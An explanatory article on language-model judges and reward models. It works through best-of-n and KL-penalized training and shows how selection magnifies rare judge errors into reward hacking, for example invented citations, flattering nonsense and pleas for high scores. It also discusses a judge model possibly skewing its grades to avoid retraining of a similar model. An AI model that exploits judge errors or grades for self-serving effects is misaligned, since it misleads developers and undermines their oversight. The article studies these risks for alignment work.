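# Why a judge model without goals still needs aligning when a policy is trained against it

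## Judges, policies and optimization pressure

In language model training, a judge is a model that scores or accepts the outputs of another model, called the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, they push it towards answers that people would call helpful, correct or safe. Post-training requires verdicts on many thousands of answers, and judges now supply a large share of them. Judges matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because training shapes the policy according to their verdicts. Critics object that somebody must then check the judge's values too.

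### What a judge is

The older form of judge is the reward model, which is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. For each preference, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built theirs from GPT-3 in this way for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

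The commonest kind of reward model, the RLHF Book notes, follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing on its own.

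The newer kind of judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave a judge a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, then asked, "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." Wang converted the gap between the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No" to a number between 0 and 1, so a narrow yes earned less than a firm one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible numbers, weighted by their probability. If the judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the score is 7.4.

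Some judges compare answers instead of grading each one separately. During the training of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open language model, a judge compared each new answer with a fixed reference answer and estimated how likely the new one was to win. The reward was based on that estimate. For research reports, the developers had a judge mark each criterion in a rubric, a written list of criteria, as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. They later reduced the three marks to two because the middle one often did not match expert preferences.

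Reward models and prompted judges overlap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on preference labels and use "LLM-judge" for both forms. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes using a language model to write the preference labels from which a reward model learns. For most purposes the difference is unimportant, because both take in text and produce a score that a later step uses.

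### Why models do the scoring

Human raters are slow and expensive. In each round of sampling on preference tasks, the developers of Step 3.5 Flash drew 8 answers to each of 512 prompts, so 4,096 answers had to be scored before the next round could begin. Lambert writes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that researchers use stand-ins because humans cost too much to query during training. So people label a sample once, and a model uses those labels to score everything that training produces afterwards.

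Answer keys cost far less than human judges, and a good one is hard to improve on. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, it checked mathematics answers with fixed rules and ran programs against test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says such rules are resistant to manipulation. For work that has no answer key, such as a short story, DeepSeek used a reward model. A key can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. According to *VerifyBench* (2025), rule-based checkers depend on many handwritten rules and are still often unreliable. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) therefore tries an exact match first and has a language model check the answer if the match fails. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash found that model-based checking beat a standard rule-based checker by an average of 2.0% on science and engineering tasks in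 a comparison over 450 training steps.

Judges add to the computing power needed for training, which gives developers a reason to use small ones. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight graphics processors each to train a policy, and another four to run judges that reason before they score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 1.7 billion parameters raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

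### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. A developer samples n answers to a prompt, has the judge score them, and keeps the one with the highest score. When n = 1, the selection has no effect. As n grows, the selected answers look less like the policy's usual output and more like whatever the judge scores highly.

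The usual measure of that drift is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. Take an answer from the new distribution, work out how many times likelier it is now than it was under the starting policy, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average over many such answers is the KL divergence. In symbols, with π for the new policy and π₀ for the starting one,

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π.

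KL divergence is measured in nats. At zero nats, the distribution has not changed. At one nat, a typical answer is about 2.7 times more likely than before, and at five nats, about 150 times. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place, and researchers commonly use it to gauge optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects outputs for high scores.

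For best-of-n the KL divergence has a compact formula:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1 when ranked by score. A single random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n answers lands below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio of these densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over winning answers is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

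For n = 10 the formula gives 2.30 − 0.90, or 1.40 nats. For n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Sampling a hundred times as many answers therefore adds only 4.5 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000. The second term is subtracted because best-of-n is slightly less selective than keeping only the top 1/n of answers, since the best of ten answers falls in the top tenth only about 65% of the time.

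Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. It is nearly exact when every individual answer is improbable, as with long free-form text, but can be far too high otherwise. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon outputs 1 almost every time, but the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

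### Reinforcement learning from a judge

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Many recent experiments use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers, often eight, to one prompt and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

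Suppose the judge accepts two answers out of eight, giving them 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The slightly altered policy then generates new answers and the cycle repeats, for 150 to 250 steps in Wang's experiments and up to 1,200 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If all eight answers score the same, the group provides no training signal. Graded scores from a judge are also attractive because they make such ties less likely. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a meaningful signal.

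Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so an answer that was extremely rare at first can become common. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps if nothing restrains it.

Developers can restrain the policy with a KL penalty. The policy then maximizes its average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Wang and Liu and colleagues both trained without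 a penalty.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point. In summarization and similar tasks, OpenAI typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, a pattern known as overoptimization. In two of Wang's pairings of policy and judge, the policy had moved 5 to 7 nats in one and 13 to 16 in the other partway through training. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 20 million samples per prompt to reach 16 nats, but such conversions are rough. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score. They advise against using nats to compare methods.

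### Measuring, filtering and training

A developer can use a judge to measure a finished model, to filter its outputs or to train it, and the pressure on the policy differs greatly between these uses.

Using a judge only to measure a model puts no optimization pressure on the model. The model does not change, so a wrong score misleads only the people who rely on it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same scoring job for different purposes, although the researchers who build them seldom cite each other. Measurement does create some pressure when developers score several versions of a model and release the highest-scoring one, which amounts to best-of-n selection among models instead of answers.

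Filtering keeps some outputs and discards the rest, using a rule such as best-of-n or a pass mark. With a pass mark, the KL divergence of the kept answers from the policy's full distribution is the negative logarithm of the share that pass, or 0.69 nats if half pass and 2.3 nats if one in ten does. This pressure does not build up from batch to batch, because filtering leaves the policy's weights unchanged and every batch is drawn from the same distribution.

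Training has no such limit, because each step adds to the changes made by earlier steps. *Step 3.5 Flash* also shows how filtering can become part of training, since it describes discarding answers with faults such as mixed languages and then training a further model on the rest.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses the same judge for benchmarking, selecting among answers, and training. If the judge returns no valid verdict on an answer, the benchmark counts an error, selection skips the answer, and training gives it no reward. The failure affects what the policy produces next only in training.

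In Wang's experiments the judge is frozen, meaning it isn't updated while the policy trains against it. In industrial practice, the judge can change along with the policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes training one model to both judge and generate.

### The score and the gold standard

A judge's score is an estimate of true quality. Researchers count the judge's errors by comparing its scores with a gold standard, which measures that quality. Wang's mathematics problems have the clearest kind of gold standard, a reference answer that the judge does not receive. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it, although the correct total is 41.

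When there is no reference answer, researchers often use a stronger model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the same role and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. This approach makes it practical to collect gold scores throughout a training run. However, the large model's preferences are not the same as what people want, and Gao and colleagues say their experiments do not capture that difference. Even when there is a reference answer, the score depends on the software that applies it. Wang rechecked 300 solutions that a judge had accepted but that had been marked wrong against the answer key, and found that the program that extracts the final answer had misread 5.7%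 of them.

During training, the policy receives the judge's score, not the gold score. The judge's score will rise if the training works at all, so *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* treats that rise as uninformative by itself and has two judges from other model families rescore the answers. Whether the gold score also rises depends on the judge's errors and on what optimization does with them. The procedure doesn't require the judge to have a goal or to prefer one outcome of training to another.

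## The regress objection and the reply that a judge has no goals

According to the regress objection, using a model to judge another model's values only moves the alignment problem, because the judge's own values need checking too. Suppose a developer does not trust a policy to give safe medical advice, and trains it on a judge's verdicts. The policy's advice now depends on what the judge scores as safe, so the developer needs a reason to trust the judge. A second judge could check the first, but then somebody must check the second.

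Researchers already build "meta-judges", models that assess the verdicts of other judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys these models, which were developed to correct known weaknesses of ordinary judges, such as sensitivity to prompt wording and unreliable or invented explanations. The survey presents meta-judging as more robust, but also devotes one of its six parts to limitations and failure modes. Another proposal is to have each generation of models, once aligned, judge the next. One critic replied that no fully aligned model exists to start from, and that each model would be at most as well aligned as its predecessor.

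The worry about a judge's "values" can mean two things. The judge may want the wrong things, in which case it might pass a bad answer because it prefers what will happen if that answer passes, as a bribed referee calls a foul to help one team. Or the judge's verdicts may be wrong, like those of an honest referee with poor eyesight. Either referee can ruin a match, but they call for different checks. A random sample of past decisions will expose the poor eyesight but may not expose the bribe, because a bribed referee can call most matches fairly and cheat only in the final.

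### What it means for a judge to have no goals

One reply to the objection is that the first reading is mistaken. A judge can be wrong, as a badly printed ruler can, but it has no plans for the policy and gains nothing from a false verdict. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Predictor, which is meant to estimate probabilities without any stake in the outcome, is based on a similar idea. If the reply is right, developers can treat the judge as an instrument and measure its errors without investigating its motives.

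A judge is goalless, in the sense the reply needs, if it does not choose its verdicts for the effects they will have, even if those effects are large. The natural test is to hold the answer fixed, change only the consequences of the verdict, and see whether the verdict changes. This test is imperfect, because a verdict might change only because the prompt is worded differently, which would be an ordinary error, or stay the same because the judge never detected the change in consequences.

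A thermometer that controls a heater has no goal of its own. Its reading decides whether the room gets warmer, but it would give the same reading for the same air if an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat as a whole is a less clear case, since it holds the room near a set temperature and corrects for an open window. *ricraz s shortform* discusses a theory on which most of the small learned drives inside an agent are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat is one, and argues for a gradual spectrum from heuristic to agent. The thermostat is near the heuristic end of such a spectrum, and the thermometer inside it is nearer still. Similarly, the judge, the policy and the learning algorithm together form a loop that pushes outputs towards high scores, even if the judge by itself is as passive as a thermometer.

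A reward model lacks goals almost as clearly. Developers fit it to recorded human choices, without taking into account how its scores will later affect a policy. If an answer ends with a plea for a high score, the reward model may well give it one, but probably because the plea resembles text that raters preferred. The score would then be a mistake in assessing the answer rather than evidence that the reward model had a plan.

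The claim that a judge has no goals is doubtful when the judge is a chat model prompted to grade. Its developers have usually trained it to achieve outcomes such as finishing a task or satisfying a user, and the same weights produce the grades. It can also reason about its situation. If the prompt reveals that low grades will cause a model much like it to be retrained, it has the information it would need to choose grades for their effects. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so, and the answer may depend on what it is grading. For example, a model could have no goals when it marks algebra but have one when it assesses a plan to replace it.

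The argument against relying on goallessness is about what happens when a developer trains a policy on the verdicts of a judge assumed to have no goals. It therefore does not depend on whether some chat models have goals when they grade. If some do, their errors remain and the goals are an additional problem.

### Two senses of aligning a judge

The two readings of the objection correspond to two senses of "aligning" a judge: giving it good aims, and making its verdicts match a standard, as a technician calibrates a thermometer.

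Research on judges often uses "alignment" in the second sense. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had thirteen models grade the answers of nine others and compared the grades with human ones. Only the largest and best judges showed reasonable alignment with humans, and even their scores differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. This comparison measures agreement and would work equally well on a judge with good aims, bad aims or none.

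A judge can have good aims without giving accurate verdicts, and the reverse is also possible. A kind teacher may add up the marks wrongly, and a con artist may be an excellent judge of honest conduct. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing how well models act on a written list of values, assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the values better is also a better judge of whether other models fit them. Models judge one another, and each model's score is an average of the verdicts on it, weighted in proportion to the judging models' own scores.

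That premise is plausible for chat models, since someone who does not understand a value will struggle both to act on it and to recognize it. It also replaces the regress with a circle, because the models provide the evidence for one another's reliability. The weighting can reduce the influence of a model with unusual verdicts, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the models share.

A judge without goals does not need alignment in the first sense, because it has no aims to correct, but it still needs alignment in the second. So the reply that a judge has only errors, if true, answers the part of the regress objection about aims but does not answer the part about wrong verdicts.

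### An error needs a standard

Calling a verdict an error requires comparing it with the right verdict, which is easy in arithmetic. When Wang's judge accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28, the answer key showed the error.

Whether a moral verdict counts as an error can depend on which values the developer puts first. Suppose a judge gives a high score to an answer that advises a doctor to keep a grim prognosis from a frightened patient. A developer who puts the patient's right to know first will count the score as an error, while one who puts the patient's peace of mind first may count it as correct. The two developers will then draw up different error profiles for the same judge, where an error profile is the full pattern of inputs on which a judge's verdicts depart from the intended standard, with the size and direction of each departure.

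Even if a judge has only errors and no goals, it therefore still depends on values, because somebody chose the standard its errors are measured against, and that choice was a judgement about what is good.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences, the obvious candidate for a standard, are a safe one. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, and they don't find it obvious what should replace those preferences. They also argue that any solution must deal with evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that undermines them. A preference for one's own group over strangers might be an example. If such an argument succeeds, a judge that agreed perfectly with human raters would still make many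 errors by a better standard.

This leads to a further regress about who checks the standard. The argument that a frozen judge without goals still needs aligning doesn't have to settle that question. It requires only that a developer has adopted some standard and that the judge sometimes departs from it. The standard can be as simple as an answer key for school mathematics.

### Barnett and Soares on a human value function

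In 2023 two writers on AI risk argued over whether a language model could serve as the judge of what humans value. Matthew Barnett, a researcher, was responding to years of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He understood MIRI's writers to have said that specifying human values in a form a machine could use would be very hard. He distinguished this problem from getting an AI to understand human values and from getting it to care about them. He took specifying values to mean producing a function that people could query for the value of any outcome.

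Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to providing such a function because it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person and stated its judgments openly when asked. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use the replies as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that this would make an AI care about the answers. Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, restated the idea as using the model's replies as a reward model and training an agent against it. Barnett agreed that this was basically his proposal and put the chance that the general strategy would work at more than 50%.

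Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Barnett had picked out the easy part. A model may correctly answer that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Soares wrote that the hard part is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a human does not do this.

Barnett thought this understated GPT-4's grasp of morality, which went far beyond cases like flat tyres. He said ordinary people could presumably identify the concepts Soares had in mind and that, to the extent they could, GPT-4 nearly could too. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that humans could do but models still could not by, say, 2028.

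Soares rejected the presumption, arguing that people cannot do it either, at least not directly or in a form fit for connecting to a superintelligent optimizer. He allowed that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by pointing the machine at the conclusions humans would reach after long reflection. Pointing it at a language model's picture of human reflection would probably turn out much worse, because small flaws in that picture would compound.

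Barnett and Soares had different tests in mind. Barnett would present the model with outcomes and compare its verdicts with those of ordinary people. Soares would have a powerful process search for whatever the model rates highest, then examine what it finds. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because the search may turn up outcomes unlike any in the first test. As models improve, Barnett's claim about ordinary questions becomes easier to accept, but that doesn't settle what a search would find.

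Barnett conceded part of this elsewhere in the discussion. He wrote that optimizing a human-level specification of values to the extreme might produce "weird bugs", and that superintelligent AI would need further methods of oversight partly for that reason. Still, his comparison with humans has some merit. If no person could pass Soares's test, then failing it is not a defect specific to language models, and a judge of human quality may be good enough wherever developers limit the optimization pressure on it.

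Another participant came close to restating the regress objection. If the model's answers are a stand-in for human values, the problem of specifying values moves to the fine-tuning that taught the model to give those answers. This worry is about whether the answers are accurate, so it applies even if the model has no goals.

### Generating faces and scoring faces

A discussion of a 2022 essay by the researcher Katja Grace addressed more directly whether a scorer can be dangerous without being an optimizer. The essay listed gaps in the usual case for AI risk. Grace questioned the claim that human value is fragile, so that leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, would lead to a terrible future. She compared this with saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. An image generator trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though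 a child drawing from memory might. She suggested that if AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining differences may be small.

In response, Soares imagined asking such a system for the "faciest possible thing". One commenter found this confused, because the natural way to ask a generator for its most probable face is to set its random inputs to zero, which produces a normal face.

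A second commenter answered that a generator was the wrong comparison. A generator produces typical faces, whereas a value function scores outcomes so that one can search for those that score highly. The matching experiment would be to search for the image that scores highest on a program that rates how much images resemble a face. When an opponent objected that neither the generator nor the scorer was an optimizer, the commenter agreed but thought this irrelevant, because a scoring function may have to withstand heavy optimization even if it optimizes nothing itself. The commenter added that withstanding such pressure is much harder than being reliable on the kinds of examples used in training.

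The opponent countered with the good point that nobody has to maximize the score. Modern image generators can combine a model of what realistic images look like with a scorer that steers them towards the requested subject. Maximizing the score alone gives poor images, as in DeepDream, an early technique known for its surreal pictures. One could likewise get a good essay by sampling from realistic essays that are good, and perhaps a good plan in the same way.

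Suppose a policy writes 1,000 essays and a judge scores them. One hundred are good and score 8, one is flattering nonsense that scores 9, and the rest score below 7. A developer who picks at random among the essays scoring at least 8 gets the nonsense about 1% of the time. With the same judge making the same mistake, a developer who always keeps the top essay gets the nonsense every time.

Sampling has a drawback, which the second commenter described as trading quality for typicality. Faces are common in photographs, so a generator that stays close to typical images can still produce good faces. The commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce bad or nightmarish faces when a scorer pushed it towards them. A plan for doing something new may also turn out badly, since there are few examples to imitate. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning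 is a similar compromise between quality and typicality, with β setting the balance.

The second commenter also doubted that better scoring alone would solve the problem. Even if many perfect human labellers replaced the scorer, a system searching for outcomes they approved of could find a sham that looks good to everyone who inspects it. Others in the discussion thought Grace's point still held. She had argued that learned models leave out little of importance, and it is not obvious that success requires a scorer that can withstand every possible search.

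Another comment described the case of a frozen judge almost exactly. In one family of reinforcement learning methods, an "actor" produces behaviour and a "critic" scores it. If developers stop supplying labels, the critic stops learning while the actor keeps learning, and the actor can drift towards behaviour that the critic wrongly scores highly.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case against relying on a goalless judge can now be put in four lines:

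1. The judge errs somewhere. On some outputs, its score departs from the intended standard.
2. Selection favours high scores. Filtering or training makes high-scoring outputs more common relative to low-scoring ones.
3. Some errors raise scores. Among the outputs that the policy can produce, some bad ones score higher than the good ones.
4. So selection concentrates outputs on those errors, whatever the judge wants.

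None of the first three lines mentions a goal. A thermometer in a cold room illustrates them. An ordinary heater can raise the reading only by warming the air, so a thermometer that reads two degrees low leaves the room two degrees too warm and does no further harm. Suppose instead that a program tries many ways of raising the reading and keeps whichever works best. Holding a match under the bulb raises the reading more than heating the room does, so the program keeps the match, even though the thermometer has not changed and still has no goals.

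The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Many errors lower scores, as when a judge rejects a correct answer because it is oddly worded. Selection steers the policy away from such answers, so the policy may lose some good answers, but this does not fill its output with bad ones. The dangerous errors are exploits, which are outputs that score highly with the judge but not under the gold standard.

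An exploit must score higher than good answers to displace them. If a judge gives exactly 1 to both correct answers and exploits, selection makes both more common at the expense of rejected answers, but gives exploits no advantage over correct ones. With graded scores, a small lead is enough. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution to the KL-penalized problem makes an exploit that scores 0.2 points above a good answer 7.4 times as common, relative to that answer, as it was before training. How much this matters depends on how common the exploit was before training. If it began at one output in a billion and good answers remain about as common as before, it will still appear in fewer than one in a hundred million outputs.

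## How selection turns a small error rate into a large one

A developer who tests a judge on ordinary outputs will probably miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000 outputs. Selection can still make that exploit the policy's usual output without any change to the judge. Simple arithmetic shows how much selection this takes and when it does not happen.

### Error profiles and error rates

A frozen judge's error profile is a fixed function of the prompt and the output. An error rate is an average taken over some collection of outputs:

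error rate = sum over all outputs y of (share of outputs that are y) × (1 if the judge is wrong about y, 0 if not).

A judge's error rate depends on the answers the policy produces as well as on the judge itself. Suppose a judge grades medical answers correctly, except that it passes any answer citing a journal article that does not exist. If one answer in 1,000 cites such an article, the judge's error rate is 0.1%. If training leads the policy to invent an article in half its answers, the error rate rises to 50%, even though the judge has not changed.

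The false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, also depends on the policy, because the policy supplies the bad outputs. Iyengar (2026) measured this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems whose fixed test cases act as a judge without goals. A more thorough set of tests showed that the original tests had wrongly passed 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's faulty programs fail in obvious ways, while a strong model's are nearly right.

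In an earlier study of the same problems, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that false positives were more of a problem for weaker models. Their result and Iyengar's can both be true, though they seem opposed, because they measure different things. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan counted the share of accepted programs that were faulty, whereas Iyengar counted the share of faulty programs that the tests accepted. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs from a weak model that is right 5% of the time, they accept 50 correct ones and, if they pass 1.5% of faulty programs, about 14 faulty ones, so 22% of the accepted programs are faulty. Out of 1,000 from a strong model that is right 90% of the time, they accept 900 correct programs and 31 of the 100 faulty ones, so 3% of the accepted programs are faulty.

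A language model judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models as judges of one another's answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own and their model family's wrong answers, and slightly fewer of those from other families. A false positive rate measured on one model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another's, or on the same policy's answers after training has changed it.

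### A filter on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, and a developer uses it to filter 100,000 answers.

| Good answers before filtering | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad answers are the same in both rows. The task in the lower row is harder, so there are far more bad answers for each good one, and the judge accepts 1% of the bad ones. Filtering still helps, raising the share of good answers from 0.1% to nearly 9%. But a developer who found that accepted answers to easy questions were usually good would be badly wrong to expect the same on hard ones. To get back to 91%, the judge would have to accept no more than about one bad answer in 11,000.

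Sampling more answers does not solve this. If the developer draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random, Iyengar's formula for the chance that it is good is

(share of accepted answers that are good) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, here 1.09%. The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts anything. On the hard task, the formula gives 5.8% for 100 samples and 8.7% for 1,000, and it never gets higher. With 5,000 samples, the batch contains at least one good answer more than 99% of the time, yet the submitted answer is still good only about 9% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues drew the general conclusion that no amount of resampling removes false positives. Lu and colleagues checked the limit on 144 pairings of a solver with a judge, and found that it predicted the actual gain better with ten attempts than with three.

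### The optimum under a KL penalty

The ideal policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used in *Direct Preference Optimization* to derive a simpler training method:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here y is one possible output for a given prompt, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy, π*(y) is its probability under the ideal trained policy, and r(y) is the judge's score for it. A small β means a weak penalty and so strong optimization pressure. exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each term on the right by their total, Z, gives probabilities that sum to one.

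Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the score in the objective, average score minus β times KL divergence, shows that any policy π achieves

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

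The formula does not include true quality, so a high score has the same effect whether or not it is correct.

### An exploit that starts at one in 10,000

Suppose every honest answer scores 6, while an exploit scores 10 and starts as one output in 10,000. The starting odds of the exploit are 1 to 9,999. It leads by 4 points, so training multiplies those odds by exp(4/β). At β = 0.4 the multiplier is about 22,000, which raises the odds to 2.2 to 1, so the exploit makes up 69% of outputs.

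| β | Multiplier on the odds | Exploit's share of outputs | Average judge score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.01% | 6.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.5% | 6.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 22,000 | 69% | 8.75 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 99.9% | 10.00 | 9.2 |

The judge gives the same output the same score in every row. If honest answers deserve a 6, the judge's error rate rises from 0.01% to 99.9%, and the average score it gives rises throughout. The larger distances are comparable to those in Wang's experiments.

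The change is abrupt, with the exploit rising from 7% of outputs at β = 0.6 to 98% at β = 0.3. A good result at a mild setting is therefore weak evidence about a slightly stronger one. Rarity gives less protection than one might expect, because the multiplier grows exponentially. An exploit that starts at one in 10,000 outputs reaches half of all outputs at β = 0.43. One that starts 10,000 times rarer, at one in 100 million, reaches half at β = 0.22, which is only about twice the pressure.

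Testing the judge beforehand may not help much. A random sample of 1,000 outputs from the starting policy has a 90% chance of not containing the exploit, and the developer would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) similarly argues that even when a judge agrees well with reference labels, a class of its mistakes can be too rare to affect the measured agreement and still dominate the optimized policy.

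In this example honest answers are all alike, so training has nothing to improve. Wahi also works out a case with five possible outputs, where quality rises at first. Two of the five are mediocre or bad but get the judge's highest scores, and together they make up 4% of outputs at the start. As the pressure grows, average true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judge correctly prefers the best output to the common bad ones. It then falls to 0.40, by which point the two overrated outputs make up 80% of outputs. With best-of-n, quality rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, the quality of the output the judge rates highest.

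Mild pressure can also add up over repeated rounds of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that most methods include a KL penalty, but that some periodically replace the starting policy in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained one, because the accumulated penalty otherwise stalls training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of this have the same ideal solution as a single round with β divided by k. Four rounds at β = 1, a setting that looks safe in the table, would therefore take the exploit to 0.5%, 23%, 94% and 99.9%. In that paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the judge's score, but true quality was considerably higher with repeated resets than with one small β. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on its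 ideal endpoint.

That caution applies to the whole calculation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this kind of exponential reweighting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. A real run may stop early or never find the best policy.

### When the judge only accepts or rejects

When the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, every accepted output gets the same multiplier, exp(1/β). Accepted outputs therefore keep their starting proportions relative to one another, while rejected ones become rarer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that as β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy becomes the starting policy with the rejected outputs removed, as in the filtering example.

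In the idealized case, strong training with that judge on the hard task above would therefore produce a policy whose outputs are 9% good and 91% bad, and the judge would accept nearly all of them. The judge's false positive rate would rise from 1% to nearly 100%, because training would have removed nearly all the bad outputs it rejects.

### What the examples assume

The policy must be able to produce the exploit, because the formula leaves a starting probability of exactly zero at zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to any text, so in practice it matters whether the exploit turns up during training. In rounds of 4,096 answers, the number used for Step 3.5 Flash, an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in about a third of rounds. At one in a billion, it would appear about once in 244,000 rounds, and training can't reward an output it never samples. Gupta and Joshi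 (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that a policy too weak to produce the trigger for an error cannot exploit it. This protection may not last, because training can reach the exploit in stages if outputs that partly resemble it also score well.

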